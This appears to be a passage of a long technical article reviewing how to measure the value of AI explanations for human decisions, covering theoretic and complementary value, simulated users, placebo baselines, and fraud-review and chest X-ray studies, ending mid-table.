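Contextual value measures how much is left to gain from the features, not whether the explanation helps anyone gain it, so a high value doesn't mean the explanation is good. For example, a blank screen has an independent value of zero but a contextual value of 0.23, the highest possible in this task.

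An explanation with low independent value can still be useful. A notice that the model is right for 80% of patients has no independent value, because it is identical for every patient, but it might stop a doctor from overruling good predictions. Guo and colleagues use this distinction to dispute Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's claim that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues argue that being able to verify a recommendation is useful only insofar as the explanation directly reveals the state, and that explanations can also help in other ways.

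### The chest X-ray example

Guo and colleagues applied the formulas to MIMIC-CXR, a large set of hospital X-rays. Two blood tests, with cut-offs that depended on age, determined whether each patient had cardiac dysfunction. The researchers adapted an existing image model to predict the disease from the X-ray. They generated LIME and SHAP heatmaps, and found the most similar X-rays with the same predicted label and with the opposite one. They scored decisions by the biopsy rule, using the biopsy as a stand-in because doctors don't usually need one to diagnose cardiac dysfunction.

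The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, so there was a worthwhile amount to gain from reading the X-rays well. Explanations consisting of similar X-rays had more independent value than LIME or SHAP, probably because a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence looked like, whereas a similar X-ray is a complete image. This ranking applies to someone who can't see the patient's own X-ray. Physicians can see it, so the calculation doesn't establish which explanation would lead to better decisions.

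The difference of 0.12 is safer to compare than the percentage. Adding one point to every score would change no decisions and would leave the difference at 0.12, but the difference would then be only about 8% of the new baseline.

### Estimating the benchmark from images or text

Counting is enough when there are only four scan patterns, but in practice every X-ray is different, and so is every paragraph of text. If 100 patients have 100 different scans, each signal occurs once, so its illness rate is either 0% or 100%. An ideal decision-maker who relied on those rates would get every diagnosis right. The benchmark would be 1.00 and the theoretic value 0.40, even if the scans were random noise.

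This is overfitting, because the decision rule fits these particular cases but contains nothing that would apply to new patients. Grouping patients doesn't necessarily fix this. If researchers put the 100 patients into random pairs and chose the best diagnosis for each pair, they would still expect to get about 76 right. That would suggest a theoretic value of 0.16, even though the pairs contain no information.

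Guo and colleagues limit the problem by clustering similar cases and checking the result on held-out data:

1. They split the cases at random into two halves.
2. They sort the cases into a certain number of clusters and use the first half to estimate the probability of each state in each cluster.
3. They choose the best action for each cluster and score it on both halves.
4. They reject that number of clusters if the first half scores 0.01 or more above the second.
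5. They repeat this for other numbers of clusters (10, 20 and so on up to 100 for the X-rays) and keep the one with the highest overall score among those that pass.

If no number of clusters passes, the procedure gives no estimate. The researchers cluster the explanations first, then divide the cases that share an explanation cluster and a prediction. A case's final cluster therefore determines its prediction and its explanation cluster, as the redundancy proof requires. Without this property, the features could appear to contain less information than an explanation computed from them.

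The estimate is biased slightly upward because the overall score in the last step includes the cases used to fit the rule. Broad clusters can also make it too low by hiding information. In the medical example, merging patterns A and B into one cluster would reduce the benchmark from 0.83 to 0.80.

An underestimate matters because people who see the original images could then exceed the calculated maximum. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that participants see the clustered signals too. Showing them a composite picture of each cluster is not enough if the model and the explanation method still use the original images. Hospitals would rarely test a diagnostic aid on blended X-rays, so in most realistic studies the benchmark is better treated as an approximation.

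Researchers can also do without clusters. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, train a statistical model to estimate the probability of each state from the signal, then choose the best action given those probabilities. They advise cross-validation (repeatedly fitting the model on some cases and scoring it on others) and checking that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The estimate includes only the information that the chosen model extracts. When the team trained five image models on the same chest X-rays, the predictions differed slightly in how much information they contained, so using only the weakest model would have given a lower ceiling.

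### Simulated users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, had already proposed a related way to screen explanations, called SimEvals (simulated evaluations). They train a machine-learning model to do the participants' task using the same information participants would see, then test it on new cases. Comparing the model's accuracy when it is given different explanations, or none, indicates which explanations contain usable information.

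They tried it on three tasks. In forward simulation, the user predicts the model's output. In counterfactual reasoning, the user says whether the output would go up if one feature increased. In the third task, the user decides whether the model's training data had a particular fault, in which some people's ages were replaced with the average age. The human results for the first task came from an earlier experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. For each of the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions and then 15 test questions. The methods included Anchors, which gives a rule that is nearly sufficient for the prediction, and a GAM (generalised additive model), which is simple enough to display as one curve per feature.

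| | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the model's output** | | |
| No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| LIME | 100% | 82% |
| **Effect of raising a feature** | | |
| No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| GAM | 64% | 46% |
| SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| LIME | 100% | 69% |
| **Finding the data fault** | | |
| Prediction only | 67% | 41% |
| LIME | 76% | 48% |
| GAM | 100% | 64% |
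| SHAP | 100% | 67% |

People did far worse than the simulated users, but the large differences between explanations appeared in both groups. In the second task, simulated users given LIME scored about 35 percentage points higher than those in the next best condition, and people given LIME scored about 21 points higher. Small differences were less reliable. In the same task, simulated users scored 5 points higher with SHAP than with no explanation, while people scored 7 points lower with SHAP, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into small gaps. The best method also changed with the task, since LIME was clearly best in the second and close to useless in the third.

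These gains differ from the theoretic value. In forward simulation, an ideal user would already know how the model behaves and would need no explanation, but the simulated user had to learn this from examples. It reached 89% after 1,000 examples without explanations and 94% after 16 with LIME. In the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues changed the model being explained from case to case, so the explanations contained information about the model that the features did not, and the redundancy proof doesn't apply. All three tasks are also about the model, whereas a diagnosis is about the patient.

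Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing ordinary decision support in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. They built simulated users for an experiment in which professional analysts had judged whether online purchases were fraudulent. The analysts saw the transaction and the model's score, with or without one of three attribution explanations. With the score alone, analysts lost 9.2% of possible revenue through wrong decisions. With explanations, they lost between 9.7% and 11.6%. Simulated users lost 9.7% with the score alone and between 7.1% and 10.3% with explanations. Neither group showed a statistically significant benefit from the explanations.

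The agreement between the two null results is weak support for the method because both comparisons were imprecise. Each condition used a different batch of 500 transactions, and the batches were not equally difficult. The fraud model's own predictions, which the explanations could not affect, lost 10.2% on one batch and 16.4% on another, a bigger spread than the one between the analysts' conditions. The simulated users also did not behave much like analysts. They predicted which transactions an analyst would flag only about as well as the fraud model's score did.

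Martin and colleagues also trained simulated users without the transaction, giving them only the score and the explanation, which listed six of the 112 features. This is close to measuring independent value. Removing the transaction raised losses from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME, but only from 7.1% to 7.2% with TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. An analyst short of time might therefore manage with just the score and the TreeInterpreter explanation, though the researchers did not test this on analysts.

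Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test, and stress that these simulated users are not designed to imitate human decisions. More recent work has tried to imitate them by asking language models to answer as participants would. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) reproduced most of the conclusions of one user study, but the results varied with the language model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extended the test to 14 models and five human studies, and agreement with people again depended on the model and the task. It also works out when a stand-in will rank explanations correctly. A stand-in that is more accurate than people still gets the ranking right if its lead is the same for every explanation. The ranking can fail when the gap between the stand-in's accuracy and people's varies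 across explanations by more than people's own accuracy does. In forward simulation, Chen and colleagues' simulated users beat people by about 18 points in all three conditions and ranked the conditions correctly. In counterfactual reasoning, their lead ranged from 12 to 30 points, and the lower-ranked conditions came out in a different order than they did with people.

### What the theoretic value can predict

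The theoretic value is most useful when close to zero. Suppose that only 12 of the 25 patients with pattern A were ill, instead of 24. Illness would still be much more common with pattern A than with pattern D, but no pattern would make it more likely than not. The best diagnosis would be "well" for everybody, with or without the scan, and accuracy could not rise above 0.72. Researchers who scored accuracy on this task should expect to find no benefit from any explanation.

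An explanation can add more than the theoretic value when people do worse than the baseline. In the changed example, a doctor who called everyone with pattern A or B ill would get 68 diagnoses right, and an explanation that discouraged this could add four more. Guo and colleagues take a gain larger than the theoretic value as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants the base rate could have produced the same gain.

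A large theoretic value is a much weaker guide, because people may already have the information or may fail to use it. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the review experiments, highlighting the words that supported the model's preferred label in Amazon book reviews had an independent value of about half the theoretic value. Yet the highlighting raised accuracy by only one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to two. Participants could read the reviews themselves, and the highlights had almost no complementary value, meaning they added little to what people's own judgements already reflected.

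The theoretic value also cannot rank explanation methods, because its formula does not include the explanation, so every method gets the same number on the same task. Independent value does differ between methods, but changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking unless one explanation is above the other in the Blackwell order.

Different explanations of the same model on the same cases can also affect people's decisions differently. Guo, Wu and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices and then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six features so that the better of their two AIs could use them but participants hardly could. With that AI, revision cut the average error by 6.0 percentage points when participants saw only the prediction and by 5.9 points when they also saw SHAP values. It cut the error by 6.9 points in a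 third group, whose display also highlighted the features through which the AI added most to what people already knew.

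## Measuring what people miss without the explanation

The theoretic value compares an ideal decision-maker with someone who knows nothing about the individual case. Study participants usually know more, because they can see the case and often the model's prediction. An explanation can only add information that their decisions don't already reflect. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a pilot in which a sample of participants decides without explanations.

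### Complementary value

Let A be the decisions people make without the explanation. R(A) is the best expected score for an ideal decision-maker who sees only those decisions and knows how often each one occurs with each true state. The complementary value, R(X) − R(A), is the part of the attainable score that can't be reached from people's decisions alone.

In the medical example, suppose doctors who see the scan and the prediction diagnose illness in 50 of the 100 patients. Of those patients, 32 are ill, and so are 8 of the 50 the doctors call well. Someone who knew only the diagnoses would put the chance of illness at 64% in the first group and 16% in the second, and would do best to agree with the doctors. That gives 32 + 42 = 74 correct answers, so R(A) is 0.74. The benchmark was 0.83, so the complementary value is 0.09. The doctors' decisions already capture the other 0.14 of the theoretic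 value.

R(A) can be higher than the score people actually get. For example, a doctor might report a 45% chance of illness for every patient with pattern A and 10% for everyone else, and so call everybody well. This doctor is right about only 60 patients. But the reports separate pattern A from the rest, which is all the best policy needs, so R(A) is 0.83 and the complementary value is zero. The doctor could still gain 0.23 by acting differently on the same information. A pilot should therefore report people's actual score as well as R(A), because an explanation might help people make better use of what they already know.

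The example also shows why asking for probabilities is worthwhile. If researchers had recorded only this doctor's diagnoses, which were all "well", they would have calculated a complementary value of 0.23.

The chest X-ray calculation probably has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues had no real biopsy decisions, so they derived decisions by applying a rule to the findings in radiologists' reports. The complementary value was about 0.12, the same as the theoretic value, which implies the derived decisions contained almost nothing useful for this task. But radiologists wrote those reports for other purposes, and a yes/no rule discards much of what they wrote. When Guo, Wu and colleagues used reports from the same collection but scored probabilities, the reports added information to the predictions of all five of their image models.

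### What the explanation itself could add

Guo and colleagues split the complementary value in the same way as the theoretic value:

- The independent part is R(A, Z) − R(A), the gain from adding the explanation to people's decisions.
- The contextual part is R(X) − R(A, Z), the further gain that only the features can provide.

The heatmap in the medical example marks either the heart or the lungs. Suppose it divides the doctors' diagnoses as follows:

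| Doctors' diagnosis | Heatmap | Patients | Ill | Best diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Heart | 30 | 25 | Ill | 25 |
| Ill | Lungs | 20 | 7 | Well | 13 |
| Well | Heart | 20 | 3 | Well | 17 |
| Well | Lungs | 30 | 5 | Well | 25 |
| All | | 100 | 40 | | 80 |

The heatmap changes the best diagnosis only for the 20 patients in the second row. The doctors called all 20 ill, but 13 were well. Changing all 20 diagnoses to "well" raises the score from 0.74 to 0.80. The independent part is therefore 0.06 and the contextual part 0.03.

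An explanation can be informative and still add nothing to what its users already know. One that always matched the doctors' own diagnoses would have an independent value of 0.14 for someone who knew nothing about the patient, more than twice the heatmap's 0.06. Its independent complementary value for these doctors would be zero, because they already have those diagnoses.

### Information that people have and the model lacks

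These calculations assume that X includes everything people know. Suppose instead that the doctors had also talked to the patients. Among the 25 patients with pattern B, they might call 12 ill, 10 of them correctly, and 13 well, 12 of them correctly. The scan alone allows 14 correct diagnoses in this group, but the scan and the doctors' decisions together allow 22. The benchmark rises from 0.83 to 0.91, and R(X, A) has to replace R(X) in the formulas. Otherwise the complementary value could even be negative.

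Comparing accuracy is not enough to detect such knowledge. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, point out that an expert can have information that no algorithm has and still make worse predictions, for instance by combining the clues crudely. They propose a test that needs no model of how the expert thinks:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are as similar as possible.
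2. Within each pair, swap the expert's two decisions with a probability of one half. Repeat this for all pairs many times to create many shuffled datasets.
3. Count how often a shuffled dataset contains fewer errors than the real one.

If experts know only what is in the recorded features, swapping their decisions within a pair of patients should make little difference. If the real decisions beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the experts must have used information outside those features.

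Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians who were deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from a standard risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. The result depends on how similar the paired patients are. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive but requires accepting worse matches. Physicians may then seem to have unrecorded information when they have only noticed a recorded difference between paired patients.

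The test is harder to interpret when the decision can change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the test to college advisers, who learn about students' interests and struggles in regular meetings. If the students an adviser helps later do better than expected from their records, the adviser may have chosen them well, or the help may have worked for anyone. The study therefore treats a link between help and results as necessary but not sufficient evidence of expertise.

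### Using the pilot to choose an explanation

Researchers can run the same calculation for any signal V, whether it is a feature, a prediction or an explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues compare the best score attainable from people's decisions alone with the best attainable from those decisions and V together. A small difference can mean either that V provides little information about the state or that people already use V.

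One test of this measure used an earlier experiment in which 5,524 online participants judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the available information value, while people deciding on their own captured about 15%. After seeing the predictions, people still captured only about 30%, so they missed much of what the AI could have contributed.

The analysis also indicated that knowing whether a video contained a flickering face would have added more to people's decisions than to the AI's predictions. This fits a suggestion in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) that explanations should draw attention to signals that the AI's predictions already reflect but people's decisions don't.

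### Fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues tested whether complementary value could explain the results of two well-known experiments. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers made up the fakes. A simple word-based model, trained on 1,280 reviews, classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

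Lai and Tan assigned 80 workers to each version of the display. After three practice reviews, each worker judged 20 reviews and earned 5 cents per review, plus a 40% bonus for each correct answer. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model, but didn't show whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "fake". The example-based explanation showed the genuine review and the fake review most similar to the one being judged.

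| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and prediction | 61.9% |
| Review, prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Review, prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guo and colleagues compared the explanations with the decisions of a group that saw only the review and the prediction. Those decisions supported a score only about 0.1 above the prior-only baseline, roughly a fifth of the theoretic value, so there was much room to improve. Adding the similar reviews or the heatmap to those decisions could supply 26% to 39% of the complementary value, and the rest would have to come from reading the reviews better.

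The heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), and the similar reviews raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). But Lai and Tan also showed one group a heatmap that shaded ten words at random, and this raised accuracy by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

### Why random highlighting helped

Random shading gives no new information to someone who can read the review, so it must have helped in another way. Lai and Tan's figures suggest that it made people more likely to follow the model, which they did on 73.4% of reviews with random shading and 78.7% with the real heatmap.

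When there are only two possible answers, a person who rejects the model's answer is right exactly when the model is wrong. Someone who follows an 87%-accurate model on a share t of reviews, without being able to tell its good predictions from its bad ones, will therefore have an expected accuracy of

0.87t + 0.13(1 − t).

This comes to 67.3% for the random shading and 71.2% for the real heatmap, compared with actual figures of about 69% and 72.5%. How often people followed the model can therefore explain nearly all of the accuracy in both groups, leaving only a point or two for any ability to spot its mistakes.

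Lai and Tan's own breakdown is consistent with this. In every group that saw predictions, people followed correct ones somewhat more often than incorrect ones. The difference was statistically significant with random shading and with the accuracy statement, but not with the real heatmap.

People followed the model significantly more often with the real heatmap than with the random one, and Lai and Tan conclude that participants got useful information from the shaded words. But most likely, the shading made the prediction more convincing, and words relevant to the task were more convincing than random ones. The plain statement about the model's accuracy did at least as well as either heatmap.

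Such a gain depends on the model being much more accurate than the people using it. People working alone did little better than chance on this task, so almost anything that led them to accept more of the model's predictions would have raised their accuracy. If the model had been no better than they were, the same display could have left their accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

### Book and beer reviews

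The second experiment used a model about as good as its users. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies where explanations helped, including Lai and Tan's, the AI alone would have done better than people working with it. They wanted a task in which people and AI could correct each other.

The researchers first ran a pilot in which online workers, without AI help, judged whether reviews were positive or negative. They were right 87% of the time for beer reviews and 85% for book reviews. The researchers then chose 50 unambiguous reviews of each kind so that the AI judged 84% of them correctly. About 100 participants saw each display, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right. They earned 5 cents per correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do just by copying the AI.

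The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Other groups also saw one of four kinds of highlighting:

- words supporting the AI's answer;
- words supporting each of the two answers;
- an adaptive version, which highlighted words for both answers only when the AI was less confident;
- an adaptive version with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When the words supporting the AI's answer were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding any explanation on beer reviews, book reviews or law-school admission questions. On beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's answer led to worse decisions when the AI was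 wrong. On book reviews, it raised accuracy in those cases by 5%, perhaps because most people found the AI's mistakes there easy to spot.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of reviews. Only the highlights for the AI's answer on book reviews added noticeable information to the decisions people made with the prediction and confidence alone, and they added little. The explanations also had little effect on accuracy, changing it by between 0 and +0.01 for books and between −0.02 and 0 for beer. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted beforehand that the explanations would not help.

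This pilot measured only people's accuracy, so it could not show what they were missing. Two people can both be right about 84% of the reviews and make either the same mistakes or completely different ones. Bansal and colleagues saw signs of shared mistakes between people and the AI. Both tended to struggle with the same book reviews, and the AI's advice helped less with book reviews than with beer reviews.

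### Limits of the reanalysis

Guo and colleagues already knew how both experiments had turned out. Two experiments are also a weak test of the theory because they differed in much more than complementary value. The fake-review model was far more accurate than its users, but the AI in the other experiment was not. If explanations mainly make people follow the AI more, they should help in the fake-review experiment and have little effect or do slight harm in the other, which is what happened. The reanalysis cannot separate this account from the one based on complementary information.

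Low complementary information also doesn't mean that highlights won't help, because an explanation can raise accuracy without adding any information, as the random shading did.

The published data from the fake-review experiment did not include the explanations shown to participants. Guo and colleagues regenerated them from Lai and Tan's description, choosing new random words for the random heatmap. The calculated values are therefore for explanations similar, but not necessarily identical, to the ones participants saw. For the book and beer reviews, Guo and colleagues had the original explanations.

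Both reanalyses also used the decisions made without explanations twice, to determine the complementary value and as the baseline for measuring the explanations' effect. If that comparison group did badly by chance, both figures would look larger and the theory would appear to fit. A separate pilot avoids this problem.

### A test planned in advance

Before their main house-price experiment, Guo, Wu and colleagues ran a separate pilot in which other people made estimates without AI. They used these estimates to choose which features to highlight, and they registered their hypotheses in advance. The display with those highlights reduced errors by about one percentage point more than the other two displays did.

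This shows that a pilot can lead to a better explanation, but the conditions were favourable because disguising two of the features guaranteed that people would miss something. The researchers acknowledge that the method still needs testing in real use.

The same experiment can be used to check how well complementary value predicts behaviour. The researchers built a second AI that was about as accurate but did not use the disguised features. They calculated that the first AI could improve on people's unaided estimates by 4.6 percentage points and the second by 2.0. The actual reductions in error, averaged over all displays, were almost equal, at 6.2 and 6.0 points.

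The first AI's small lead came from the group with highlighting, where it reduced errors by 6.9 points, compared with 5.3 for the second AI. If the groups were of similar size, these averages imply that the second AI did slightly better in the other two. People apparently made little use of the first AI's extra information unless it was highlighted.

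## Designing the comparison

A pilot shows what people miss when they decide without an explanation. Testing whether the explanation helps requires an experiment in which people make some decisions with it and others without it. Researchers have to choose which groups to compare, who takes part, what to assign at random and how to score the results. Two studies of the same three fraud analysts differed in some of these choices and in their results.

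### The prediction-only control

Guo and colleagues call the measured effect of an explanation its behavioral value. In the notation used so far, it is

B(X, Ŷ, Z) − B(X, Ŷ),

where B is the average score people actually achieve, not the score of an ideal decision-maker. The first group sees the case, the model's prediction and the explanation. The second group, the prediction-only control, sees everything except the explanation. If chance determines who sees the explanation, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so the difference in their scores estimates what the explanation did. It can be negative.

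Comparing explained AI with no AI doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) tested Prescience, which predicts dangerously low blood oxygen and lists the factors behind each prediction. Five anesthesiologists estimated patients' risk from recorded surgeries, with Prescience's help for about half of the cases. The researchers scored them by AUC, the probability that a patient who goes on to have low oxygen gets a higher risk estimate than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

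| | Risk during the whole operation | Risk in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Doctors with the risk score and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with Prescience, but they would have done better still by copying its score and ignoring the explanation. Lundberg and colleagues observe that doctors who moved away from Prescience's estimate were more likely to be wrong than right. If doctors who saw only the score would have reached 0.72 on the first task, then the explanation added 0.04, but if they would have reached 0.80, it lowered their result by 0.04. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because no doctor saw the score alone. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable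 ML Methods*. They accept that the study is compelling evidence for the system as a whole, but find no evidence in it for the explanations.

A group without AI is still useful because it shows whether a hospital should use the system at all. Researchers who also want to know whether explanations improve decisions need three groups, one without AI, one with AI but no explanations, and one with both.

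The control group should see everything the other group sees except the explanation, which doesn't always mean seeing a prediction. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The explanations told readers what features to look for but gave no verdict, so the right control was the text alone. The researchers had trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct answers, using a simulator fitted to about 21,000 earlier human decisions. With these explanations, people were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than in the comparison groups. Those groups included people who saw explanations from the same model without this training, so the experiment tested whether the content of the explanations mattered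 as well as whether having one helped.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation can change decisions regardless of its content. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a psychology experiment in which people were more willing to agree to a request that came with a reason, even one with no meaningful information. The survey also reports a proposal to use such "placebic" explanations, rather than no explanation, as the baseline in explainable AI studies.

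It is better to have both baselines. The behavioral value then splits into two parts:

- The effect of presence is the placebo group's score minus the prediction-only group's score.
- The effect of content is the real-explanation group's score minus the placebo group's score.

In the hotel-review experiment, for example, random highlighting accounted for 0.07 of the heatmap's 0.10 gain in accuracy. Rong and colleagues include both baselines in their checklist for user studies, and they recommend the random one for studies that compare explanation methods.

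A study that compares explanations only with placebos can show that their content matters without showing that they help. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), online workers solved chess puzzles with an AI assistant. Useful explanations led to significantly higher puzzle scores than placebos, although people were about equally satisfied with both. However, the study had trouble showing the expected differences from a third group that got no explanations. If the placebos distracted people, the useful explanations could have led to higher scores than the placebos without being any better than no explanation.

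Placebo groups are uncommon. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that in the few earlier XAI studies that used them, empty explanations could make people agree more with an AI or trust it when they shouldn't. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in language models that stood in for non-expert readers of household energy forecasts. Written explanations raised the models' stated confidence without making them more accurate on any of five tasks, and a placebo test traced the extra confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. People may respond differently, as the fraud analysts described below did.

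A placebo explanation also has to be believable. Users who notice that an explanation is nonsense may stop reading it or start to doubt the prediction next to it. The placebo group then differs from the real-explanation group in trust as well as in the explanations it sees.

### Who takes part and what to randomize

An application-grounded test needs the people who normally do the work and, as Amarasinghe and colleagues stress, enough data to separate the explanation's effect from chance. These requirements often conflict because experts are scarce. A researcher can recruit hundreds of people online to judge hotel reviews, but a company may employ only three fraud analysts. Online volunteers are suitable when the intended users are members of the public, as in the experiment on AI-written text, but they are a poor substitute for professionals if the test is meant to show whether an explanation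 tells those professionals anything they don't already know.

With enough participants, researchers can assign each person at random to one version of the display. Nobody's experience with one version then affects their decisions with another. The drawback is that some people are more skilled than others, and many decisions by one person contain less information than the same number by different people. If each person makes m decisions and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, the variance of the group's average is

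1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be if all the decisions were independent. With 20 people, 50 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The group's 1,000 decisions are then worth about 170 independent ones. An analysis that treats them as 1,000 will make the result look far more certain than it is.

Alternatively, every person can use every version. This removes stable differences in skill from the comparison but introduces order effects, because people improve with practice and get tired. They may also learn from the explanations which clues matter and keep using those clues once the explanations are gone, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they are.

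Researchers can reduce order effects by counterbalancing, which means giving different people the conditions in different orders. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people decided whether to grant parole without AI, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a fairness-related explanation. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a study of this size can give each order to eight people. Practice and fatigue then affect all three conditions about equally. Counterbalancing doesn't fully remove the effect of lessons learned from explanations, because those lessons help only in later conditions.

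Researchers also have to decide which cases appear with an explanation. If one condition gets easier cases, its users will seem better at the task. Assigning cases at random prevents systematic differences in difficulty, and using the same cases in every condition, with different people, also removes chance differences. Guo and colleagues add that raw averages are often not enough, and recommend a statistical model that adjusts for trial order and differences between people.

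### The first fraud study

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on a real fraud-review task with three professional analysts. An online retailer used a model to score each purchase for fraud risk. The system automatically approved low-risk purchases and declined high-risk ones, and human analysts reviewed those in between. The analysts in the study saw details such as the shipping address and the customer's history, and had to accept or decline each purchase.

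The experiment had three stages, always in the same order. The analysts first reviewed 200 purchases without the model's score, then 200 with it. In the last stage they reviewed 300 purchases with each of three attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features that had contributed most to the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The researchers selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent.

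| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate sales blocked | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 s |
| Purchase and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 43 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations appeared to recover much of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues report this improvement among their main conclusions. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as statistically significant, but in the original tests no explanation differed significantly in accuracy from the score alone. The gains were between 5 and 9 percentage points, and Jesus and colleagues had planned the last stage to detect differences of 15 points.

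The ranking also depends on the share of fraud in the sample. Half the purchases in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the retailer's real review queue. If the analysts had made each kind of error at the same rate in the real queue, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the purchase only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations, so working without the model would no longer have come out best. But their error rates would probably have changed, because analysts who are used to seeing mostly legitimate purchases may approve too many when half are fraudulent.

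### Scoring decisions in dollars

Accuracy gives equal weight to a blocked customer and a missed fraud, and to a $10 purchase and a $1,000 one. In a second study with the same retailer and analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues measured what the errors cost. Their metric, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue perfect decisions would have produced.

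For a purchase worth v dollars, they count three amounts:

- Wrongly blocking a legitimate sale costs (β + δλ)v. The chance of losing the sale, β, is 0.5, because the customer may pay another way. The chance of losing the customer for good, δ, is 0.1, and λ = 3 means that the customer's future business is worth three times the current sale.
- Approving a fraud costs 3v, which includes the lost goods, card-company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.
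- Correctly approving a legitimate sale brings in (1 + λ)v, or 4v.

Blocking a legitimate $100 sale costs $50 + $30 = $80, while missing a $100 fraud costs $300. The paper gives the fraud parameter as −3 but adds it to the losses in its printed formula, so every missed fraud would reduce the regret. The parameter has to be positive in that formula for the metric to make sense.

These costs also determine when an analyst should block a purchase. If p is the probability of fraud, blocking is better when 300p > 80(1 − p), or when p is above 21%. If decisions were scored by ordinary accuracy, the threshold would be 50%.

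The following example has 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 85 × $400 = $34,000. The first three rows use error rates close to those in the second study.

| | Sales blocked | Frauds missed | Accuracy | Loss | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only | 16 | 8 | 76% | $3,680 | 10.8% |
| Purchase and score | 10 | 8 | 82% | $3,200 | 9.4% |
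| With LIME | 7 | 9 | 84% | $3,260 | 9.6% |
| Approve everything | 0 | 15 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

Adding the score removes a quarter of the errors, but only the less expensive kind, so regret falls by just 1.4 percentage points. Adding LIME raises accuracy again but slightly increases the loss, because the loss from one more missed fraud exceeds the savings from three fewer blocked sales. Approving everything gives the highest accuracy but also the highest loss.

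### The second fraud study

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15% and showed the analysts 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. They also let analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. An escalated purchase counted as a correct decision but added ten minutes to the time.

Two of the conditions were placebos. One listed six features picked at random from the full set. The other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or whether the price contained a 4, each with a random colour. The last column of the table subtracts the ten-minute penalty, using the published escalation rates.

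| What analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Escalated | Time per decision | Time without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79 s | 44 s |
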